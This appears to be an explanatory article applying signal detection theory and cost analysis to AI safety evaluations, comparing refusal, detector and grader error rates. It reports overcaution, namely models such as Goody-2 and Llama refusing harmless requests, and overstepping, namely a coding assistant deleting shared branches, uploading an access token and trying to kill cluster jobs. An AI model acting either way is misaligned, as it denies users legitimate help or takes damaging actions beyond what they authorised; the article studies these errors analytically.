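# Measuring both false alarms and misses in AI safety evaluations

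## The two errors and why one score cannot show both

Many AI systems are meant to stop harmful requests. A chatbot should decline to explain how to poison someone, and a filter around the chatbot should block the request if the chatbot does not. A safety evaluation tests how well a system does this. Researchers usually send the system a set of requests and report the percentage it stops.

A system that screens for danger can make two kinds of error. It can let something dangerous through, which is a *miss*, or stop something harmless, which is a *false alarm*. Radar operators and doctors who read X-rays can make the same two errors, and AI researchers have borrowed signal detection theory, which was developed in the 1950s to study them.

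A *case* is whatever the system has to judge, which may be a request to a chatbot, an action such as deleting a file, or a whole working session. A case is dangerous if the system should stop it and harmless if the system should leave it alone, however alarming it looks. The system raises an *alarm* when it refuses, blocks or flags a case. The two correct outcomes are a *hit*, which is an alarm on a dangerous case, and a *correct pass*, which is a harmless case that goes through.

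| Outcome | A model that refuses | A detector that blocks or flags | A grader that labels test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | refuses a dangerous request | blocks a dangerous action | labels an unsafe response unsafe |
| Miss | answers a dangerous request | lets a dangerous action run | labels an unsafe response safe |
| False alarm | refuses a harmless request | blocks a harmless action | labels a safe response unsafe |
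| Correct pass | answers a harmless request | lets a harmless action run | labels a safe response safe |

Two rates summarise the four outcomes:

- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes)

Machine-learning papers call the hit rate "recall" or the "true-positive rate", and the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate". The miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The hit rate and false-alarm rate have separate denominators, because the first counts only dangerous cases and the second only harmless ones. A researcher who tests a model only on dangerous requests, however many, therefore learns nothing about how it treats harmless ones.

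*Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are dangerous. The builder of a test set chooses its prevalence, while in real use prevalence depends on what people ask for. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, or hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). Unlike the two rates, precision depends on prevalence. When dangerous cases are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits.

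The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which a system acts. Lowering it makes the system catch more dangerous cases but also stop more harmless ones. In some detectors, the threshold is a number that an engineer can set. A chatbot has no such setting, but its operator's instructions can make it quicker or slower to refuse.

### What counts as an alarm

For a model that answers requests, the alarm is a refusal. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use the convention in the table, where refusing an unsafe request is a hit, refusing a safe one is a false alarm, and any other response counts as no alarm. Some responses are neither refusals nor plain compliance, such as asking what the user means or giving limited help that leaves out the dangerous part, so Gupta and Tanwisuth sort responses into six types. They point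 out that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, so a sensible question about an ambiguous but harmless request can be counted as a false alarm.

A detector is a separate classifier or monitor that watches requests, outputs or actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, the AI company's programming assistant, which can run commands on a user's computer. The classifier checks riskier actions before they run, and each block counts as an alarm. Its miss rate is the fraction of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless actions it blocks. Whether an action is dangerous depends on what the user authorised as well as on the command. In one case, a user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and it began deleting the copies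 on the shared server. The same deletion would have been harmless if the user had explicitly asked for it.

The classifier's two stages also show the effect of a threshold. Anthropic instructs the first stage to err on the side of blocking, which keeps misses low and false alarms high. The second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. It clears most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

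The grader is the easiest of the three to get confused about, because its cases are responses, not requests. A model that refuses a dangerous request scores a hit, but the refusal is a safe response and therefore a harmless case for the grader. The grader's alarm is the label "unsafe". A miss by the grader makes the tested model look safer than it is, and a false alarm makes the model look more dangerous. Both error rates can be high. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether models hold up against prompts designed to get around their refusals, uses an ensemble of automatic graders that judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its developers deliberately tuned the ensemble to keep misses low, accepting more false alarms.

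### A system that refuses everything

In early 2024 a satirical chatbot named Goody-2, which refuses every request, appeared online. When a Wired reporter asked it why the sky is blue, it declined, saying the answer might lead someone to stare at the sun. Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots* quotes the exchange. Lacher, one of the chatbot's makers, boasts on the page *GOODY-2* that it scored 0% on accuracy tests.

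Goody-2 would score 100% on a safety test that contains only dangerous requests, and no model could score higher, however good its judgement. Its false-alarm rate is also 100%, but a test with no harmless requests cannot measure it.

The same reasoning covers less extreme systems. Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests at random. It will refuse about 70% of the dangerous ones and about 70% of the harmless ones. Any system that ignores the content of its cases will have a hit rate about equal to its false-alarm rate. So a high hit rate is evidence of judgement only if the false-alarm rate is lower.

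Real models can come close to refusing everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then in a disguised form. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were disguised, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful requests would rank Llama above Qwen on the disguised requests, 99% to 91%, even though Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones and Qwen refused them much less often.

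The collapse is specific to that combination of model and disguise, since the same Llama model kept some of its gap (59% against 41%) under a second disguise. One could also argue that a model is right to refuse all disguised text, since few people with an honest purpose send it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. Their argument holds whichever policy is better, because a reader who sees only 99% and 91% cannot tell which model has which policy.

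The problem affects tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) as well as tests of chatbots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents. Most of them measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that declines every task would get a good score, just as a safe agent would.

### Models A and B

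An invented example makes the difficulty more exact. Model A refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 20% of harmless ones. Model B refuses 80% of dangerous requests and 4% of harmless ones. With 100 requests of each kind, and a system like Goody-2 for comparison, the counts are:

| System | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 4 | 96 |
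| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A test with only dangerous requests would produce only the first two columns. On that test, system A is 15 points ahead of system B, and the system that refuses everything is ahead of both.

A might refuse more of the dangerous requests because it is better than B at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Or it might be no better at this and just refuse on weaker evidence. In that case, B's developer could match A's hit rate by lowering B's threshold for refusing, without improving B's ability to distinguish them, and B would then refuse more harmless requests too. Both explanations fit the scores of 95 and 80. A buyer choosing between the models would want to know which is true, and so would a developer whose model's score rose from 80 to 95 after safety training.

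Two models may differ in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or in their readiness to refuse. Evaluators need to test harmless requests to find out which, but raw error counts are not enough. Model A makes 25 errors in 200 requests and model B makes 24, but the errors are of different kinds. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell requests apart (*d'*) separately from the readiness to refuse (*c*).

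It is tempting to fold both rates into one number instead. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) does this with the F1 score, a standard average of precision and hit rate, counting a refused harmful request as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm. It is a real improvement on the hit rate alone, since false alarms now lower the score. For the four outcomes it works out as

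F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

On the 200 requests above, A has an F1 of 0.88 and B has 0.87. If the test keeps the 100 dangerous requests but increases the harmless ones to 1,000, the same two models raise 200 and 40 false alarms, and their scores fall to 0.48 and 0.73. The ranking flips because the test builder added more harmless requests. Different pairs of rates can also give the same F1, so a reader can't work out the misses or the false alarms from F1 alone. Publishing the two rates separately avoids both problems and requires only one extra column.

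### What each error costs

The most obvious harm from a false alarm is that someone does not get help they needed. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) draws on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Defenders have to discuss attacks in the same words attackers use, and models refused legitimate requests because of those words. Developers sometimes knowingly accept this kind of harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier on one of the company's models flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

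The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. When the Claude Code classifier blocks a harmless action, the assistant receives the reason and tries another way, so the usual result is one retry. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A person whose chatbot refuses a harmless question may have no other way to get an answer.

False alarms also change how people behave. In its original mode, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file, which amounts to an alarm on almost everything it does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the prompt-skipping mode.

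Users who leave the prompts on approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes, though a plan may give people more to disagree with. If the suspicion is right, false alarms cause misses, because someone who has stopped reading the prompts will approve a dangerous command too.

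The harm from a miss is whatever damage the undetected case causes. For a coding assistant, that is often lost work or a leaked secret. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, which includes cases where the assistant deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to the structure of a live database. In another incident, which the classifier stopped, the assistant tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

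The worst case is far worse in biology, and Anthropic chose to err heavily towards false alarms there. It launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false alarms and knew they would frustrate legitimate biologists, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. The blocked questions went to a less capable model, so a biologist with a harmless question could still get an answer.

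## Separating the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory converts a model's hit rate and false-alarm rate into two numbers, *d'* for its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and *c* for its readiness to refuse.

Signal detection theory grew out of military electronics. According to Acoustics Today (2021), a research group at the University of Michigan developed it in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector, and Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations. David Green and John Swets extended it into a general theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. The Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets* traces the idea back to radar experts of the Second World War. The claim that wartime radar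 operators used the theory's best-known graph, the ROC curve, is harder to document. The blog post *roc history* checked two sources cited for it and found no ROC curves in the older one, from 1947, while the other dates from 1954, well after the war.

### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a single number can express how much evidence of danger each request gives a model. A request for a soup recipe gives almost none. A nurse's question about the lethal dose of paracetamol gives a lot, although it is harmless. A dangerous request phrased as chemistry homework may give little.

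A graph of how often harmless requests give each amount of evidence of danger would show a hump. Dangerous requests would form another hump further to the right, because they give more evidence on average. Every threshold produces some errors because the humps overlap. If they didn't, a threshold between them would produce none.

In the standard version of the theory, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds the threshold. The hit rate is the share of the dangerous hump to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless hump to the right of it. Moving the threshold left increases both rates.

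An evaluator sees the refusals but not the evidence behind them. If the humps are normal, though, the two rates are enough to work out where each hump sits relative to the refusal threshold, because each share of the area under a normal curve corresponds to a distance from its mean. The function *z* makes this conversion. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point with a share p of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. Further to the right, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.95) = 1.64. The curve is symmetrical, so z(0.2) = −0.84.

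To derive the two measures, we put zero at the mean of the harmless hump and measure distances in standard deviations. The mean of the dangerous hump is *d'* ("d-prime"), the threshold is t, the hit rate is H, and the false-alarm rate is FA.

- A share FA of the harmless hump lies above t, so t = −z(FA).
- A share H of the dangerous hump lies above t, so the threshold is z(H) below that hump's mean, and d' − t = z(H).

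Combining the two equations gives the distance between the humps:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

*d'* measures discriminability. A *d'* of 0 means the distributions for harmful and harmless requests coincide, and the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart at all.

The criterion *c* is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the humps, which is at d'/2:

c = t − d'/2 = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

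A negative *c* means that the model refuses readily, and a positive *c* means that it is reluctant to refuse. At zero, the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. Published values may not be directly comparable because sources define *c* differently. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* uses *c* for the quantity called t here, and the formula in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lacks the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

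### Which model is the better judge?

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 1.645 | −0.842 | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Model B | 80% | 4% | 0.842 | −1.751 | 2.59 | +0.45 |

Model B refuses less and has a slightly higher *d'*. If its developer lowered its threshold until it also refused 95% of dangerous requests, the theory predicts that it would refuse about 17% of harmless ones, compared with Model A's 20%. Model A's 15-point lead on dangerous requests therefore comes from its readiness to refuse.

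Model B's advantage in *d'* is only 0.10. With 100 requests of each kind, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.37, so the test gives hardly any evidence about which model is better at telling requests apart. The difference in *c* is 0.86, with a standard error of about 0.19, which is good evidence that Model A refuses more readily.

By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-8B's *d'* in the test by Zhang and colleagues fell from 2.69 on plain requests to zero on disguised ones, even though its hit rate rose.

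The percentage of correct decisions mixes the ability to tell cases apart with the readiness to refuse. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Another has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a *d'* of about 2, but the second person scores 74% correct rather than 84% because they are more willing to say "old".

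Language models can show the same pattern. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the request in a fresh conversation. A hit here is a refusal that the model correctly predicted. Llama 3.1 405B was better than GPT-5.2 at telling which requests it would refuse (*d'* of 3.29 against 2.40), but its predictions were right less often (80.0% against 88.9%), mostly because it predicted refusal far too often (*c* of −0.86). A developer who looked only at accuracy might mistake this threshold problem for a poor ability to tell the cases apart.

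### The ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. A system that never refuses sits in the bottom left corner, and one that refuses everything sits in the top right. Systems that ignore the content of requests lie on the diagonal between those corners. A perfect system, which refuses every dangerous request and answers every harmless one, sits in the top left corner.

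A model with a given *d'* can reach only some of the points on this graph. As its threshold falls, it moves from the bottom left to the top right along a curve that bulges towards the top left corner. A higher *d'* gives a curve with a larger bulge. This table gives the hit rates on three such curves:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d' = 1 | Hit rate on Model A's curve | Hit rate on Model B's curve |
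|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 56% | 60% |
| 4% | 23% | 77% | 80% |
| 10% | 39% | 89% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% | 95% | 96% |

Changing the threshold moves a model up or down within a column. Better discrimination moves it to a column further right, where it catches more dangerous requests at the same false-alarm rate. If safety training raises a model's hit rate from 77% to 95%, the false-alarm rate shows which of these changes happened. A rise in false alarms from 4% to 20% would mean that only the threshold had changed, moving the model along Model A's curve.

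If a detector gives each case a numerical score, an engineer can trace its real ROC curve by trying every threshold on those scores. A chatbot gives only a decision, so each version of its instructions yields one point. Gupta and Tanwisuth draw their ROC curves from the formula, using each model's average *d'*, and note that the curves do not come from trying different thresholds.

### What the area under the curve hides

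Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under the standard assumptions, Model A's AUROC is 0.961 and Model B's is 0.967.

The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. For the same reason, it does not measure how many errors a detector makes once it is running. A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 could still block nearly everything if its threshold were set too low.

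AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. For example, two invented detectors, X and Y, both have an AUROC of 0.92. For X, the humps have equal width and *d'* is 2. For Y, the dangerous hump is twice as wide as the harmless one, because some dangerous cases are obvious and others are well disguised. The centres of Y's humps are 3.16 harmless-hump standard deviations apart.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate of X | Hit rate of Y |
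|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 66% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

An operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1% should choose Y, which catches almost twice as many dangerous cases. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, X is better. The AUROC doesn't show either difference, so a report on a detector should also include its hit rate at a false-alarm rate that an operator might accept.

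### When the humps differ in width

*d'* is also misleading for Detector Y, because it changes with the threshold even though the detector itself gets no better or worse. An evaluator would calculate a *d'* of 2.74 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 2.00 at 20% and 1.58 at 50%. Kornbrot (2005) points out in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* that when the two distributions differ in width, a *d'* calculated at one threshold is no longer free of bias.

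Several points on the ROC curve are enough to check whether the two humps are equally wide. If both humps are normal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line. Its slope is the width of the harmless hump divided by the width of the dangerous one, so equal widths give a slope of 1. In practice, slopes vary, as Swets noted in a 1986 review of accuracy measures that preferred those allowing for this variation.

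Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested this on language models, using factual questions instead of dangerous requests. Four small open models gave 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured a model's confidence by the average log-probability it gave to the tokens in its answer, then tested how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The points fell almost exactly on straight lines, as they should if the humps are normal. But the slopes ranged from 0.78 for Mistral-7B to 1.18 for the base version of Llama-3-8B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. The order of the four slopes was the same on a second set of questions.

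Refusals may behave differently from factual answers, but differences of this size would matter when comparing Models A and B. A line with a slope of 0.88 passes through both models' points, so if the evidence from dangerous requests were 13% more spread out than the evidence from harmless ones, A and B could be the same model with two thresholds. With a slope of 0.78, Model A would be better at telling the two kinds of request apart. One pair of rates per model isn't enough to determine the slope, so a small difference in *d'* between models with very different thresholds is weak evidence that one tells cases apart better than the other.

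### Settings that change more than the threshold

Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, may not work as a threshold that an evaluator can adjust. Changing it also changes the answer the model produces, so the evidence itself may change.

An earlier analysis of three of these models found that raising the temperature shifted the criterion and also increased sensitivity, meaning how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli later scored the answers better and found that, between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the amount of information confidence gave about correctness barely changed for three of the four models and changed markedly only for the base version of Llama. The two analyses used different measures and temperature ranges, so they do not contradict each other outright. Still, whether a setting moves only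 the threshold needs to be tested for each model. System prompts, the operator's standing instructions to a chatbot, come closer to moving only the threshold, since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that they affect *c* much more than *d'*.

The original automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Correcting this also lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79 and moved it from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was.

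Errors in the labels can also make a useless score look good. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), answer length seemed to be a competitive predictor of correctness when the grader compared the wording of answers, because the grader's errors depended on length. With a grader unaffected by length, length was the worst predictor. A safety test would have the same problem if, for instance, its grader tended to label long responses unsafe and the detector being tested also flagged long responses.

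### One number for every case

The theory also places all cases on a single scale of evidence, but real requests differ in more than one way. A model may be good at spotting weapons questions but poor at spotting fraud. Its overall *d'* then depends on the mix of requests in the test.

Suppose that half of the harmless requests in Model A's test are hard negatives, which look dangerous on the surface, and the other half are ordinary requests. Model A refuses 38% of the hard negatives and 2% of the ordinary requests, which gives 20% overall, as before. Its *d'* would be 1.95 and its *c* −0.67 on a test with only the hard negatives, compared with 3.70 and +0.20 on a test with only the ordinary requests. The model would seem quick to refuse on the first test and slow to refuse on the second, even though its behaviour had not changed.

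In Gondil's results, GPT-5.2's *d'* was 2.40 over all requests, but only 0.51 on requests that it usually answered but sometimes refused. A value of *d'* therefore describes a model on a particular set of cases, and two models' values are comparable only if the models were tested on the same set.

Some systems may not have a graded scale of evidence. Landy describes a theory in which an observer either detects the signal or does not, and sometimes gives an answer that contradicts that internal state. The ROC curve then consists of two straight lines instead of a smooth curve. A simple keyword filter is close to this, since a request either contains a listed word or doesn't. Such a filter has no threshold to adjust, and the curve that *d'* implies would include combinations of hits and false alarms that the filter cannot reach.

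### Perfect scores and small tests

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. This is a practical problem in safety testing, where many models refuse every dangerous request in a test. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each of the four outcomes:

H = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (hits + misses + 1)

FA = (false alarms + 0.5) ÷ (false alarms + correct passes + 1)

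According to Landy, correcting every result is less biased than correcting only the rates that need it. The correction makes little difference for Models A and B, lowering *d'* to 2.43 and 2.53. A system that refuses all 100 dangerous and all 100 harmless requests now gets a *d'* of 0 and a *c* of −2.58, which describes Goody-2 fairly.

When a model makes no errors, however, its corrected *d'* depends mostly on the size of the test. It is 3.73 on a test with 15 dangerous and 15 harmless requests, 5.16 with 100 of each, and 6.58 with 1,000 of each. Gupta and Tanwisuth use this correction. Because of cost, they tested three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the other ten. They warn that the different sets of requests limit comparisons of *d'* between models. If many rates are close to 0 or 1, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends fixing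 the test itself, which may be too easy or too short.

### Responses that are neither refusal nor compliance

The theory needs a yes-or-no decision, so evaluators have to count clarifying questions and limited help as either refusals or non-refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted both as non-refusals in their experiment, where clarifying questions alone made up roughly a third of the responses. Counting both as refusals would change the hit and false-alarm rates for the same conversations, and therefore *d'* and *c*.

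The rule for counting partial refusals can reverse a ranking. Gondil's main analysis counted them as refusals, and GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Llama at predicting its own behaviour. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's fell only from 80.0% to 79.7%. GPT-5.2 often refuses one part of a request and helps with another, which Llama seldom does. Evaluators who publish a *d'* should therefore also publish how they counted partial refusals, and preferably the number of responses of each type.

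### Where to put the threshold

Neither *d'* nor *c* shows where a threshold should be. Textbooks call a *c* of zero "unbiased", but this only means that the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. A filter for questions about biological weapons may need a very negative *c*, and a coding assistant that asks for approval too often may need a higher one. Landy shows how to calculate the best threshold from the costs of the two errors and the prevalence of danger, but an evaluator can't get those figures from the hit and false-alarm rates.

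## Weighing errors by their costs and by how rare danger is

A formula from decision theory combines the harm of each kind of error, how common danger is, and the two error rates. A developer can use it to choose a threshold or to choose between Model A and Model B.

### Expected cost

Let π be the prevalence. A randomly chosen case is a miss if it is dangerous and the system lets it through, which happens with probability π × miss rate. It is a false alarm with probability (1 − π) × false-alarm rate. Multiplying each probability by the average harm of that error gives the expected cost per case:

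expected cost = π × miss cost × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm cost × false-alarm rate

An evaluator can measure the harm from misses and false alarms in money, lost hours or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both. Only the ratio of the two harms affects which system causes less harm overall, so it is convenient to count a miss as some number of false alarms.

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are dangerous and 999,000 are harmless, and the two models produce these counts:

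| | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 950 | 50 | 199,800 |
| Model B | 800 | 200 | 39,960 |

Model A catches 150 more dangerous requests than Model B and raises 159,840 more false alarms, which is about 1,066 for each extra catch. It is therefore cheaper only if one miss does more harm than about 1,066 false alarms. On the test with 100 requests of each kind, the same calculation gives 16 ÷ 15, or about 1.07. The models are the same in both calculations, and only the prevalence differs. In general,

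break-even cost ratio = (1 − π)/π × (difference in false-alarm rates) ÷ (difference in hit rates)

Two trivial systems belong in the comparison as well, one that answers everything and one that refuses everything. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the cheapest of the four depends on the cost of a miss:

| Harm of one miss, in false alarms | Cheapest system |
|---|---|
| Less than 50 | Answer everything |
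| 50 to 1,066 | Model B |
| 1,066 to about 16,000 | Model A |
| More than about 16,000 | Refuse everything |

A model with a respectable score can still be worse than no screening at all if misses are fairly harmless. When misses are harmful enough, the best option is Goody-2, a chatbot built to refuse every request.

### The best threshold

The table compares the models at their current thresholds. If the developer can move the threshold, the same costs determine where it should be set.

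Suppose a request gives the model an amount of evidence x. Refusing does harm only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is P(harmless | x) × false-alarm cost. Answering has an expected cost of P(dangerous | x) × miss cost. The model should refuse when answering would cost more. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the request is dangerous are π/(1 − π) times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that evidence is among dangerous requests than among harmless ones. Rearranging gives the rule: refuse when

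likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π × false-alarm cost ÷ miss cost

If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the rarity of danger and the severity of a miss cancel out. The right-hand side is almost exactly 1, so the threshold belongs where the two humps are equally high. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the right-hand side is about 10, and the model should refuse only on evidence that is at least ten times as common among dangerous requests as among safe ones.

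With two normal humps of equal width, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d'x − d'²/2), where x is the distance from the harmless mean. Setting this equal to the right-hand side and solving for the threshold gives

best *c* = ln(right-hand side) ÷ d'

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how many false alarms a miss would have to be as bad as to justify an existing threshold. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, Model A's *c* of −0.40 is the best choice if a miss is as bad as about 2,700 false alarms, and Model B's *c* of +0.45 is the best choice if a miss is as bad as about 310. The developers may never have considered these numbers, but anyone who finds them absurd has a reason to move the threshold.

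The rule is simpler for a detector that outputs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% are dangerous. It should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + miss cost). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one.

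This version still depends on prevalence, because the probabilities do. A detector calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are dangerous will give probabilities that are far too high where danger is rare. A case that it rates at 50% has a likelihood ratio of 1, so at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 the true probability is 0.1%.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Bayes' rule also gives the precision, the share of alarms that are right:

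precision = π × hit rate ÷ [π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

| Prevalence | Precision of Model A | Precision of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, about 210 of every 211 refusals by Model A are mistakes. Such figures surprise most people because they judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and forget how rare the danger is. Psychologists call this the *base-rate fallacy*.

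Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then applies the same reasoning to software that detects intrusions on a computer network. A small office might log a million records a day and suffer two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At that false-alarm rate, catching just 70% of intrusions would lower precision only to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate here.

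Axelsson believed that security staff would soon ignore a system if half its alarms were false. This was a guess based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had tested it for intrusion detection.

Low precision does not prove that a threshold is wrong. Model A raises about 210 false alarms per hit, but it is still better than answering everything if a miss does more harm than 210 false alarms. However, the expected-cost formula assumes that the hundredth false alarm does as much harm as the first, and that a person who receives an alarm acts on it. Neither assumption holds if reviewers stop reading the alarms, so precision matters most where a human has to respond. Automatic refusals don't depend on a reviewer's attention, though users might leave if too many harmless requests are refused.

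The opposite statistic, the share of passed cases that are harmless, is nearly useless when danger is rare. It is 99.99% for Model A, 99.98% for Model B and 99.9% for a system that never refuses anything.

### What single scores assume

Researchers who want one number usually choose a standard score. Each such score contains an assumption about costs, and some also change with prevalence. These are the values for Models A and B:

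| Score | A, half dangerous | B, half dangerous | A, 1 in 1,000 | B, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.960 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.880 |
| Geometric mean | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.876 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| F2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

*Accuracy*, the share of correct decisions, gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a system that never refuses is 99.9% accurate and scores higher than both models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

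*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the hit rate and the correct-pass rate, so prevalence (π) does not affect it. But giving the two rates equal weight means counting one miss as equal to (1 − π)/π false alarms. That is 999 false alarms if 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and about a million if 1 in a million is. Plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy on a test set that is half dangerous, so it weights errors the same way there. The *geometric mean*, the square root of the hit rate times the correct-pass rate, is also unaffected by prevalence. It penalizes extreme systems more, and a system that refuses everything scores 0, compared with 0.5 on balanced accuracy.

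*F1* ignores correct passes, and its assumption about costs shifts with the score itself. Suppose a detector catches one more dangerous case at the price of k extra false alarms. From the formula for F1, the score stays the same if k = 2/F1 − 1. A detector with an F1 of 0.88 can therefore afford only 1.3 false alarms for another catch, while one with an F1 of 0.04 can afford about 49. There is no reason why the harm of a miss should depend on the quality of the detector. *F-beta* lets the evaluator give misses more weight. In F2, for example, a miss counts as much as four false alarms in the denominator:

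F2 = 5 × hits ÷ (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms)

The allowance still changes with the score, however, and the table shows that the ranking of A and B still flips with prevalence.

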